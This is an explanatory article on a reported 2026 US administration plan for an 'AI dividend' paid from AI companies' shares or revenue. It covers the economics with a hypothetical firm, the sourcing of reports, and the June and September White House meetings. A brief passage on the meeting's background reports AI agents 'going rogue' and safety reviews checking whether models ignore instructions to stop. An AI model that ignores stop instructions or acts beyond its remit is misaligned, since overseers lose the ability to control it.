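# The Trump administration's proposed "AI dividend" for Americans

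## What is an "AI dividend"?

An "AI dividend" is a payment to members of the public out of artificial intelligence (AI) companies' revenue, profit or shares. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering a plan to direct part of these companies' revenue to American citizens, and that the subject would probably come up at a White House meeting with the companies' leaders. The meeting, held on 29 September, ended without an announcement of such a programme.

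"AI dividend" is a political label with no legal definition. Politicians, companies and reporters have used it, or a similar term, for schemes that differ in where the money would come from and who would get it. Some might produce no cash for years.

### Revenue, profit and market value

A small hypothetical company, Tern, sells an AI bookkeeping assistant to 2,000 shops for $5,000 a year each. Its annual revenue, the total from sales before subtracting costs, is $10 million. Staff, rented computers, electricity and everything else cost $8 million, leaving $2 million in profit (ignoring tax).

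Tern has one million shares, each a small slice of ownership, and investors are trading them at $60, so the company's market value is $60 million. That figure reflects what buyers think Tern's future profits are worth today, not how much cash it has, so it can be thirty times what Tern earned this year. If a company's shares don't trade on an exchange, investors usually use the price from the latest private sale.

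A promise to give the public "5% of Tern" could therefore mean $500,000 a year (5% of revenue), $100,000 a year (5% of profit), or a one-time transfer of $3 million in shares instead of cash (5% of market value).

Suppose that in its second year Tern rents far more computing power to build a new product. Sales grow, but costs grow faster, and the company loses money. Investors still think the product looks promising and bid the share price up to $90.

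| Tern | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $12 million |
| Costs | $8 million | $17 million |
| Profit or loss | $2 million profit | $5 million loss |
| Market value | $60 million | $90 million |
| 5% of revenue | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 5% of profit | $100,000 | nothing |
| 5% of the shares, at market price | $3 million | $4.5 million |

A company that owes a percentage of its revenue has to pay whenever it sells anything, even if it is losing money. In year two, Tern would have to take $600,000 from its savings or raise it from investors, and its loss would grow to $5.6 million. A percentage of profit would bring the public nothing that year, because Tern would have no profit. Real AI developers have also had revenue but no profit. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

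Even in a good year, a charge on revenue takes a larger share of a company's profit than of its sales. Tern keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, so a 5% charge takes a quarter of its profit. A supermarket chain that keeps 3 cents on the dollar would lose money under the same charge.

### Dividends for shareholders and for citizens

When a company makes a profit, its board of directors can keep the money in the business or pay some of it to the owners as a dividend. Every ordinary share receives the same amount. If Tern's board pays out half of the first year's profit, or $1 million, each of the company's one million shares receives $1. An investor who owns 5% of the company, or 50,000 shares, gets $50,000.

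That is a small payment on a $3 million holding, and the board could have paid nothing. Fast-growing technology companies often pay no dividend for years. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, and its parent company, Alphabet, paid its first dividend in 2024. Until then, shareholders who wanted cash had to sell some of their shares.

The same caution applies to the very large sums cited in discussions of government shareholdings. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. A government would have to sell the shares to hand out the full amount, and it could do so only once.

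A dividend is normally a payment to a company's shareholders, but one paid to citizens gives them no shares, no vote at company meetings and nothing they could sell. The best-known American example is in Alaska, where people qualify by living in the state. A state-owned corporation, the Alaska Permanent Fund, invests money that originally came from oil. According to Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026), the fund pays residents an annual dividend and in recent years has also helped support the state's budget.

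Calling the payment a dividend also implies that people are entitled to it as owners, unlike a welfare benefit, which the state chooses to give. Supporters of an Alaskan model for AI told Reuters that the technology relies heavily on data the public created, which would give the public something like an owner's claim. Trump used similar language in June 2026, describing concepts in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies", according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. He was more offhand on 29 September, when he said of payments to people who live near data centres that "you could call it a dividend because the dividend sounds right", as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026).

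### Stakes, revenue shares, taxes and funds

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company, held as shares. A government can buy one, accept one as a gift or require a company to hand one over. Suppose Tern gives the government 5% by creating new shares. It would have to add about 52,600 shares to the existing million, leaving the current owners with 95% of the company. Tern would pay no cash, but at the year-one valuation the current owners' holdings would shrink from $60 million to $57 million.

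The federal government already holds stakes of this kind. In 2025 it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for billions of dollars in manufacturing funding and became the company's largest shareholder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. Axios notes that the federal money in such deals was often originally meant to be given without taking an ownership stake.

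Shares normally carry votes as well as a claim on profits, so a large enough stake brings influence over what a company does. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed that large AI companies give the government a 50% stake and seats on their boards. He argues that his bill would let the federal government block decisions that could harm Americans, according to Fortune (Ma, 2026). A stake of a few per cent would ordinarily give the government little power to do so.

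A revenue share pays the recipient a fixed percentage of a company's sales, whether or not the company makes a profit. The recipient gets no ownership, no votes and no benefit from a rising share price. Between year one and year two, the holder of 5% of Tern's shares gains $1.5 million on paper, while someone entitled to 5% of its revenue receives an extra $100,000.

A tax is a payment required by law. Lawmakers can base it on revenue, profit or something else, and companies do not always have to pay it in cash. Sanders's plan is a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in stock, which would give the government an equity stake. Axios reported that Trump was also discussing government stakes in June, but voluntary ones.

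A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds investments and may spend or distribute the returns. Sanders would put the companies' stock into one. In April 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed a similar fund called the Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens. Such a fund needs a payout rule that sets how much it distributes each year.

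If the government's $3 million of Tern shares went into a fund that had to distribute 4% of its value each year, the fund would owe the public $120,000. Tern's dividend would bring in $50,000, so the fund would have to raise the other $70,000 by selling shares or from other investments. If it kept selling shares faster than the remaining ones gained value, the fund would shrink.

### Three proposals under one name

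The September reports described a national payment to citizens, funded by part of AI companies' revenue. Developers that lose money could contribute too, because the payment would come from revenue rather than profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it is exploring a similar "digital dividend", which Reuters describes as payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. The two may differ, since a tax on the sector could fall on profits and exempt companies that lose money.

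A national payment from government-held shares would work differently, and it was called an "AI dividend" first. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026), published by the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES on 5 June, described senior officials exploring equity stakes in leading AI companies as a way to share the gains of the boom with the public. Households would receive money only if the government obtained shares, the shares produced cash, and the government chose to pass it on. In the Intel deal, the government got shares but did not promise households anything.

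The public evidence for the share-based version is also uneven. Trump said on the record in June that he was talking to the leaders of the largest AI companies about the government acquiring "pieces" of their firms. When a reporter asked whether the partnership could take the form of dividend payments, he said he was considering the idea, according to *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces'*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS. The more specific suggestion that returns on the government's stakes could fund a dividend for households came from NOTUS's own reporting. SiliconANGLE repeated it and cautioned that the size of the stakes was unclear. The Washington Examiner presented an equity stake and "some type of public dividend" as alternatives. On that reading, the government might take shares and keep the returns, or pay the public without owning any shares.

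On 29 September, Trump described local partnerships between companies that build data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, and the towns and counties that host them. The companies would help schools and perhaps pay teachers a bonus and residents a "dividend". Companies could make these payments to residents, called community dividends here, without going through the Treasury. IANS reported that Trump announced no formal programme, funding requirement or mechanism for distributing these benefits.

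Community dividends might win over some of the residents near planned sites who have objected to the noise, the demand for water and land, and the possible effect on their electricity bills. The national proposals address a different complaint, that AI will make a small number of people very rich while everyone else gets nothing. Tern's $500,000 would come to $50 each in a town of 10,000 people, but only about a seventh of a cent each if divided among roughly 340 million Americans.

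Trump's remarks about host communities are easy to confuse with the national proposal because he used the word "dividend" on the day the national idea was supposed to come up. But those remarks don't show that he had settled on a payment to every American, and the lack of a local programme doesn't show that the administration had dropped the national idea. Official documents may also use different terms from now on, because Trump signed an order for federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI".

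### The main people

- Donald Trump, the president, has spoken publicly about government stakes in AI companies, about dividend payments and about local benefits near data centres.
- Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, runs the department that collects federal taxes and sends out most federal payments. He attended the 29 September lunch, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported for the Associated Press.
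- Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, heads the department that made the Intel deal.
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had by June spent about a year pressing the administration to give the public a stake in AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), which added that industry supporters had in mind stakes of 1–5%.
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was at the September lunch too. His company had said by late June that it was exploring a tax-funded digital dividend.
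- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, is the author of the 50% stock tax.
- David Sacks was the White House "AI czar" until his time as a special government employee ran out earlier in 2026. He has cautioned against government stakes in large AI companies, and AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) still counted him among Trump's advisers in late September.

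## What was reported in September 2026, and what came of it?

In September, the administration was reportedly considering a national payment funded by AI companies' revenue. After the 29 September meeting, Trump instead talked about self-regulation, a new official name for AI and the benefits of data centres for the places that host them.

### The claim about revenue

The claim is hard to trace to a first report, so it is unclear who the source was, what percentage of revenue they had in mind and whether every citizen would qualify. The source matters because "considering" could mean that Treasury staff were working out the cost of several options, or that one adviser had mentioned an idea to a reporter.

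Trump had already said in June that he was considering dividend payments, and in July he hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies but gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, South China Morning Post). But the June talks were about shares, while the September claim was about revenue. The administration may have changed its plan, or someone may have been describing the June idea again and used "revenue" loosely to mean any money that comes from AI companies. It is hard to tell which without a draft or an official speaking on the record.

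On 24 September, Axios reported the date of Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson's planned meeting with tech CEOs, citing one source familiar with the plans. A source confirmed the date to Reuters, and ABC News' *Trump, House Speaker Johnson expected to meet with tech CEOs on AI* (2026) also relied on unnamed sources. The next day, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson will reportedly meet tech CEOs*, on the technology news site The Next Web, that no outlet had named the companies taking part or published an agenda.

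Stan's article doesn't mention a dividend, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because reporters then knew little more than the date and the hosts.

### Why the meeting took place then

The stated reason for the meeting was safety. Earlier in September, Amodei had called on the leading AI companies to slow down, and Musk and Altman had also asked for time to let safety measures catch up, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Companies had been reporting more cases of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "going rogue". On 28 September, the day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns.

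Other company leaders disagreed. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger and argued that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. Trump called the warnings a hoax. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any global scheme to control the technology.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had wanted a meeting for weeks. House Democrats were urging him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Stan reported that Johnson answered in mid-September that he would call members back only if there was a solution to vote on. He first wanted a summit with Trump, the leaders of Congress and the heads of the major AI developers, according to the same report. The House then left Washington until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Unless Johnson recalled members, any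 dividend that needed a House vote would have to wait at least five weeks after the lunch.

Johnson also described the agenda, which he expected to cover the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play", according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). He had already ruled out a temporary halt to AI development because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China.

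Johnson's description of the lunch doesn't rule out a conversation about dividends, since the hosts may not have announced everything discussed there. But a dividend would not have addressed the warnings that led to the meeting, because sending every household a cheque would not make AI agents easier to control. Slowing AI development would not, by itself, give anyone a share of the money either.

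### Who was there

A seating chart that Trump posted online showed Huang on his right and Musk on his left. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also attended. Government attendees included Vice President JD Vance, Bessent and Johnson, who hosted the lunch with Trump.

Accounts of the group's size vary. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*, for The Next Web, that Axios had obtained a list of 31 expected guests. IANS put the number of technology leaders at about 40.

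Altman did not attend. He had long campaigned for a public stake, which made him the executive most likely to raise the subject. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, who could have raised it instead.

Bessent's presence is also weak evidence of a plan for a dividend. The Treasury would probably have to help run a national payment, but a Treasury Secretary has many other reasons to have lunch with the heads of some of the world's most valuable companies.

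Technology executives could also have discussed a dividend with Trump before the lunch on 29 September. Altman, Zuckerberg and several others attended a state dinner at the White House for Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, on the 24th, and Amodei had dinner with Trump on the 27th.

Accounts of the discussion at the lunch give little detail and mostly come from Trump. He described an "unbelievable feeling in this room" and said the executives wanted to do the right things. One chief executive who attended said Amodei had raised concerns about AI safety.

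### What Trump announced

| Subject | Before the meeting | On 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Johnson expected a discussion of what companies and the government should do | Company leaders signed a voluntary accord, and Trump backed self-regulation |
| A national payment from AI revenue | The administration was reportedly considering one | Trump announced no such programme |
| Data centres | Residents and officials in parts of the country were objecting to new sites | Trump said companies would help host communities and suggested a local "dividend" |
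| The name "AI" | Trump had proposed "super intelligence" at the United Nations | Trump signed an order changing the term that federal agencies use |

The accord was the main result on safety. Trump said that he and a large group of company leaders had signed it and that it would include internal and external reviews of the technology. Such reviews, by a company's own staff or by outsiders, might test whether a model helps people make weapons or ignores instructions to stop.

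Kinnard reported that further details were not immediately available, so it was unclear who the outside reviewers would be, whether they could publish their findings, or what would happen if a model did badly. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that stopped following it might embarrass itself but would not be breaking the law. The features Trump described concern the safety of AI systems, not payments to the public.

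Trump presented this as an agreement on self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own safety rules. He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation "automatically". But those agencies mainly investigate and prosecute violations of existing law. They can't punish a company for releasing a risky model unless the release broke a law.

Trump's opposition to new safety rules doesn't show that he would oppose a compulsory dividend. A president who wants companies to regulate themselves could still make them share their money, just as Alaska could tax an oil company heavily without telling it how to drill.

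The renaming order was more formal than the accord, but it doesn't concern payments either. It covers federal agencies' official communications and non-statutory documents. Existing laws still contain "artificial intelligence" because a president can't rewrite a law by executive order. Trump objected that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

The order also asked Trump's science adviser to suggest how the government should define "super intelligence", IANS reported. A definition could matter if the government had to decide which companies should pay for a dividend. The guests at the lunch ran businesses as different as Nvidia, which sells chips, Amazon, which sells a wide range of goods, and Anthropic, which sells access to its models. Depending on how the government defined an AI company, "AI companies' revenue" could mean Anthropic's sales or a large part of the American technology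 industry's.

The White House also issued a fact sheet. The only sum in IANS's account of it is more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses advanced computing to speed up research in fields such as medicine and energy. The government announced that money for research, whereas a dividend would collect money from the companies and pay it to the public.

### The "dividend" for people near data centres

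Trump first predicted that companies would be "very generous" to host communities, "both financially and otherwise", and later in his remarks suggested that money could go directly to teachers and residents. This was weaker than a promise, since he didn't name a company that would pay or a county that would receive the money.

Kinnard's account of what the executives had agreed to was also narrower. He reported that they would try to reduce opposition by giving local schools more financial support or taking steps to lower energy costs. Neither would require a company to pay residents a dividend.

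Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a county with 8,000 residents and offers $2 million a year in local benefits. Divided equally, that would give each resident $250. The money could instead fund a $10,000 bonus for each of 200 teachers, or lower everyone's electricity bill. A retired couple might prefer the $500, while a family with three children might care more about keeping good teachers.

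The plan would also need rules on who counts as a resident. People in the next county might live close enough to hear the data centre's cooling fans and see its power lines but receive no dividend. The rules would also have to cover students who move away for college and families who arrive in November. Trump's remarks left all these ordinary administrative questions open, though Alaska has had to answer similar ones for its own dividend.

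The advertised payment might also be larger than the community's net gain. Trump argued that data centres could bring in tax revenue, raise local incomes and increase property values. But local governments sometimes offer tax breaks to attract large projects. If the county in this example gave up $3 million a year in property tax to attract a data centre that would have come anyway, the public would be $1 million a year worse off even after the company paid its $2 million. Residents might still be pleased with their $250 each, since a cheque is easier to notice than missing tax revenue.

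People would qualify for a national payment wherever they lived, so a family in a city with no data centre could receive the same amount as a family next door to one. The money would come from companies chosen by the government, under one set of rules. The amount of a community dividend could depend on how well each county bargains. A county with cheap land, spare electricity and several interested companies could ask for a lot, while one that badly needed jobs and was competing with twenty other places might accept a new school gymnasium.

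A company would offer a community dividend partly to get a site approved. Trump said he wanted data centres built in America and warned that other countries would otherwise "make a fortune" from them. He suggested that continued opposition would force companies to build overseas or in other locations. A community with no planned data centre has no approval to give in return, so it would receive no payment under this approach even if AI put many of its people out of work.

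Community dividends would be much easier to start, however. Developers of large American projects sometimes sign community benefits agreements, contracts that set out what they will provide locally. One company and one county could include a payment to residents in such a contract, and the county could sue if the company didn't pay. A national programme would need a way to raise money from many companies, rules on who qualifies and a way to pay hundreds of millions of people. The first real "AI dividend" could therefore be a local one, which would be poor evidence that a national payment was on the way.

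## How did the idea reach the White House?

Sam Altman reportedly brought the idea to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before the president discussed it in public. Altman proposed a gift of shares, and the detailed accounts of the talks up to July 2026 are also about shares.

Almost everything known about the 2025 conversations comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Trump has spoken about the idea on the record since June 2026, but his remarks are vague, and people close to some of the companies disputed parts of them.

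### Altman's pitch

Altman first pitched the idea directly to Trump in early 2025 and then raised it periodically with senior officials, according to two anonymous sources in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs* cites one anonymous person who gave the same date and said Altman's proposal included having OpenAI and other AI companies donate equity to start a fund. CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The three accounts agree, but they may share some sources.

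A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had in mind a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, which are tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children. The federal law that created those accounts did not pass until July 2025, so the comparison probably describes a later version of the pitch, or is how the source explained it afterwards.

Trump didn't take up the idea publicly at the time. But he became much keener on government shareholdings, and after the Intel deal in August 2025 he said he hoped for "many more cases like it". NOTUS reported that by June 2026 the government had invested directly in at least ten companies. One of its sources said Trump had argued in private that taxpayers should benefit from AI. Yet Semafor reported that in 2025 his officials had dropped a broader plan for a sovereign wealth fund because they were worried about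 the national debt.

OpenAI published a version of the idea in April 2026 as a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund. The paper did not mention Altman's conversations with Trump. When NOTUS later asked about them, an OpenAI spokeswoman referred the reporters to the paper.

### The first week of June 2026

Altman was in Washington that week. On Wednesday 3 June he met Bernie Sanders, who had just announced his plan for a 50% public stake in AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) described the meeting as perhaps a surprising overture from Altman. Altman also met Mike Johnson and some White House officials, whom OpenAI did not name. The company said he was promoting public-private collaboration on AI but wouldn't say whether that included a fund for the public.

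NOTUS first reported the talks on 4 June. Three people told it that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with major AI companies about the government acquiring some of their shares. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, saving the Treasury a large sum. The government had spent about $9 billion on its 10% of Intel, and OpenAI alone was worth many times more than Intel had been at the time.

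Only one of the three sources mentioned the household dividend, and only as an example of a public purpose the returns could fund. The sources also said that the details were still changing, that it was unclear how a company could legally give shares to the government, and that a deal might never be reached. A White House spokesman declined to comment.

A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not talking with the administration about giving it equity. So the "major AI companies" in the report did not include Anthropic, one of the two developers then preparing the largest stock market listings.

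### What Trump said on Air Force One

The next day, reporters asked Trump about the idea as he flew to Wisconsin. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) is more useful than the news stories about the exchange because it includes the questions.

A reporter first asked Trump whether he was considering government stakes in AI companies. Trump talked about the Intel deal, which he said had made the country about $50 billion. Later, another reporter asked whether he had spoken to Altman or anyone else about equity stakes. Trump said there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and that he had spoken to "all of them". He added that all the big companies were coming to the White House, "probably next week".

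He gave a political reason as well as an economic one. If Americans benefited from the success of AI, he said, "they're going to like it better".

Trump was then asked about dividends, though part of the question is inaudible on the recording. He answered, "We'll see. I mean, we're going to see," and added that a partnership would be a beautiful thing and would make people rich. NOTUS reported that Trump said he was considering dividend payments. That is a fair summary, but he also says "we'll see" about many things he never does. He didn't mention an amount, a date or who would qualify.

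NOTUS treated the remarks as confirmation of its report. They showed that Trump liked the idea of public stakes, and he said he was discussing it with company leaders. When a reporter pointed out that Sanders had proposed something similar, Trump replied that he had been talking about it "for the last year", which roughly fits the reported timing of Altman's pitch. But he did not say that the idea came from Altman or describe any conversation from early 2025, so the account of Altman's role still depends on anonymous sources.

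It was also unclear who would own the shares, since "pieces" given "to the American public" could mean government or individual ownership. In the Intel deal, which was Trump's own example, the government is the shareholder. But under OpenAI's plan, Americans would own the shares individually, according to a source familiar with the plan cited in *ما تفاصيل خطة منح الأمريكيين حصصاً بأسهم شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (Miller, Murgia and Hammond, 2026), a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic.

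### The companies' surprise

The AI company leaders Trump said he would meet learned about the meeting from his remarks to reporters, three sources told NOTUS for *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. By the afternoon of Monday 8 June, the White House had not told the leaders when or where it would take place. Miller and colleagues reported that the announcement also surprised some White House officials, and that even Altman had no plans to be in Washington that week.

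Trump's claim that he had spoken to "all of them" also looks doubtful. People close to Anthropic, speaking anonymously, told three outlets that the company had not discussed equity with the administration. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said on the record that he hadn't "had a dialogue" with the White House about the proposal, according to Semafor. Four people told the Washington Examiner that certain companies had not taken part in the conversations Trump described. One guessed that Trump had talked to one person and exaggerated.

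Several of the newspaper's sources thought that person was Altman and that he wanted government shareholders as insurance. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one said. Sources in the AI industry may well work for OpenAI's competitors, so their comments are better evidence of how rivals saw the proposal than of why Altman made it.

A former senior Trump aide explained the missing meeting differently. He called the announcement an "opening move" and said Trump often declares that something is happening in order to make it happen. He expected the executives to come eventually because the president could "turn off the money".

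Companies had reason to be careful about objecting in public, because they needed the government's permission or help for much of their work, including building data centres and releasing new models. Spokespeople for OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Google declined to comment to NOTUS. Miller and colleagues reported that people in the industry thought the most likely result was a set of small, voluntary donations of shares, led by OpenAI.

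### The June meeting

At an Oval Office signing of an immigration enforcement bill on 10 June, a reporter asked Trump when he would meet technology executives about government stakes and what the partnership could look like. Trump said he would meet "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly", according to the transcript that Senate Democrats (2026) published. "We're talking about giving back something to the public," he said, and predicted that the public would become very rich.

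Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) took Trump's "giving back" remark as an apparent reference to a government stake. The question he was answering, from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, supports that reading, and the outlet also presented his answer as being about stakes. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*, wrote that Trump had confirmed the meeting with the executives would still take place. On 5 June he had expected it "probably next week", but by 10 June, midway through that week, he had not given a date.

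Two days later the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which made a meeting about sharing the industry's wealth harder to arrange. On 17 June, Semafor reported that the promised meeting had not happened, that the talks about stakes were at an early stage, and that no decision had been made. Officials had been discussing where any shares should go, and Bessent and Lutnick favoured different options. Executives at companies including Microsoft and Meta had reacted coolly to the idea. One AI lobbyist doubted that any company, including those that had spoken well of the idea, would make a real effort to carry it out.

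Trump had lunch with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google that same day, but this was at the G7 summit in France with other world leaders, not the White House meeting he had promised. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that they discussed coordinating AI standards between countries. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the group had also talked about children's online safety and keeping AI available around the world. He didn't mention government stakes, though someone may have raised them privately.

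As far as the public record shows, that meeting did not take place in June. Trump had lunch with a similar group of executives at the White House on 29 September, almost four months after he first announced the visit, but by then the stated subject was safety.

### The 5% proposal

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The newspaper's anonymous sources said Altman had raised the idea with officials including Trump, Lutnick and Bessent (relayed in Al Arabiya English, *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake*, 2026). The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion.

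The company would donate the shares, and other American developers would put similar stakes into the same fund. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) listed Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants but said it was unclear whether any would agree.

The word "offered" in that headline may be too strong. Al Arabiya English wrote that OpenAI had "discussed" a stake, and a source told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and neither the companies nor the White House responded to its questions. Altman may have mentioned 5% as a reasonable figure without his board having agreed to give anything away.

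OpenAI had a lot to gain from good relations with the administration at the time. In late June it had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, so it was discussing a gift worth tens of billions of dollars with a government that was helping to decide when it could sell its newest product. Investors told Axios that the proposal looked like a publicity stunt, and one who held shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". If Altman really had been pitching the idea since early 2025, it didn't originate in the dispute over GPT-5.6, but that dispute could explain why he was still pressing it in the summer of 2026.

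### The "contribution" remarks

Trump returned to the subject on 6 July, at an Oval Office event to launch Trump Accounts. A reporter asked whether the accounts might hold Bitcoin. Trump talked about cryptocurrency, China and power plants, then said that something similar could happen in AI, with "a contribution to the people of our country".

He joked that he was giving away inside information and asked Paul Atkins, the head of the agency that regulates the stock market, whether that was allowed. "Scott, you know what I'm talking about," he said to Bessent. He expected the AI companies to make the contribution "because they're making tremendous amounts of money". He then moved on to medical research without explaining what the contribution would be, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the event.

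Trump had just been thanking Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company, his wife Susan and other donors. The Dells had promised $6.25 billion to put $250 into the accounts of 25 million children. Trump introduced his remark about AI by pointing to "what you're seeing here with the kids". In that context, the word "contribution" most naturally suggests that AI companies would make a similar gift to the wider public.

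The gift could still have been shares. Brad Gerstner, a major investor in OpenAI and Anthropic who had campaigned for Trump Accounts, was at the event. In June he had told the Financial Times that he was encouraging founders and companies to donate shares directly to citizens. Later, a reporter said that the president of SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to donate shares to the accounts, and asked Trump whether he had spoken to Elon Musk about further donations. "I speak to everybody," Trump said. When the reporter specified share donations, Trump said yes, then began talking about how much he liked geniuses.

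Trump also said that day that he wanted to work with Congress on a separate plan for adults, modelled on a scheme in Australia, probably the country's compulsory retirement savings system. He did not connect this plan with AI companies, so it should not be counted as a version of the AI dividend.

Chow concluded from the exchange with Bessent that administration officials were discussing the idea. That is likely, since Semafor's sources had already described Bessent's role in such talks, but Bessent did not answer on the record.

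### Late July and August

There is no public report of an offer, a draft or a meeting about the dividend in late July or August. The government and the AI companies were in regular contact, but about safety testing. Google gave officials access to a cybersecurity model before its release in July, and on 4 August the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether officials were still working on the dividend in private.

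### From shares to revenue

By the time the subject came back in September, the money was supposed to come from revenue.

| Date | Where the money would come from | Who described it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Donated shares | Altman, in his pitch to the administration | Anonymous sources |
| 4 June 2026 | Shares given up voluntarily | Three people who spoke to NOTUS | Anonymous sources |
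| 5 June | "Pieces" of the companies | Trump | On the record |
| 10 June | "Giving back something" | Trump, answering a question about stakes | On the record |
| 2 July | A donated 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps of other companies | People who spoke to the Financial Times | Anonymous sources |
| 6 July | "A contribution" | Trump | On the record |
| September | Part of the companies' revenue | Unclear | No named source |

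Trump probably changed only his wording when he went from "pieces" to "giving back" and then "a contribution." He said "giving back" when a reporter asked him about stakes, and "a contribution" four days after the Financial Times described a donation of shares. He may have wanted a vaguer term because some Republicans disliked the idea of government ownership. Senator Ted Cruz, who stood near him at the July event, had said in June that the federal government shouldn't be in the business of holding equity in private companies. "A contribution" would offend fewer people and could also mean cash.

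Switching to revenue would be a substantive change, because the companies would have to hand over cash every year. Officials had a practical reason to consider it. Revenue would produce cash immediately, while AI companies were spending their money on growth, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor he didn't expect them to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". In July, people outside the administration were already suggesting other ways to get cash from the industry, Axios reported, including a percentage of companies' pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process.

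But neither Trump's remarks in June and July nor the reports of private talks from those months mention a percentage of sales. The closest he came was on 6 July, when he said the companies would contribute because they were making so much money. Loose wording in September therefore seems at least as likely as a decision to abandon shares, especially since there is no sign that the administration had ever formally adopted that approach.

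## How could the government collect the money?

The administration has not published a method for collecting an AI dividend. It could negotiate a percentage of sales with each company, tax the industry, accept stock as a gift, or ask for stock or a percentage of sales in return for federal money, contracts or approvals. It has already given Intel federal money in exchange for stock, and given Nvidia permission to export chips to China in exchange for a percentage of those sales.

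### A revenue share agreed with each company

In the simplest case, a company and a federal department would sign a contract that set a percentage and listed the sales it covered. Every quarter the company would add up those sales, send the department a statement and pay the Treasury. The department would need the right to inspect the company's accounts, as a shopping centre does when it charges a shop a percentage of its takings.

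A company may pass the cost of the charge on to other people. If Tern, the small bookkeeping company, owed 5% of its sales, it could raise its price from $5,000 a year to about $5,263 and keep as much from each shop as before. The shops would then fund the dividend, and their owners would get some of their own money back. But Tern could pass on the full charge only if few shops left for a cheaper rival. Otherwise its investors would earn less, or it would hire fewer people and offer smaller pay rises. Separate contracts make the cost harder to pass on, because a rival that negotiated a lower rate or refused to sign could keep its old price.

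Tern could also reduce what it owes without losing customers. If the contract covered only AI software, Tern could charge $3,000 for the assistant and a separate $2,000 for training and support, and owe $150 per shop instead of $250. Or it could sell through a subsidiary that had not signed the contract. The government's lawyers would have to anticipate such moves.

A company paying a share of its revenue would owe the same amount even if it made a loss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cited a report that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Any share of its revenue would in effect come out of money investors had put in to build the business. Anthropic was in a better position. It was approaching its first profitable quarter, and its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was nearly $47 billion in May.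 A 5% share of that would be about $2.35 billion a year.

### What counts as AI revenue?

Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, but Google earns most of its money from advertising. Google shows AI-written answers above many search results and has used machine learning for years to choose which ads people see. Depending on the definition, its AI revenue could include only a few subscription products or most of the company's sales.

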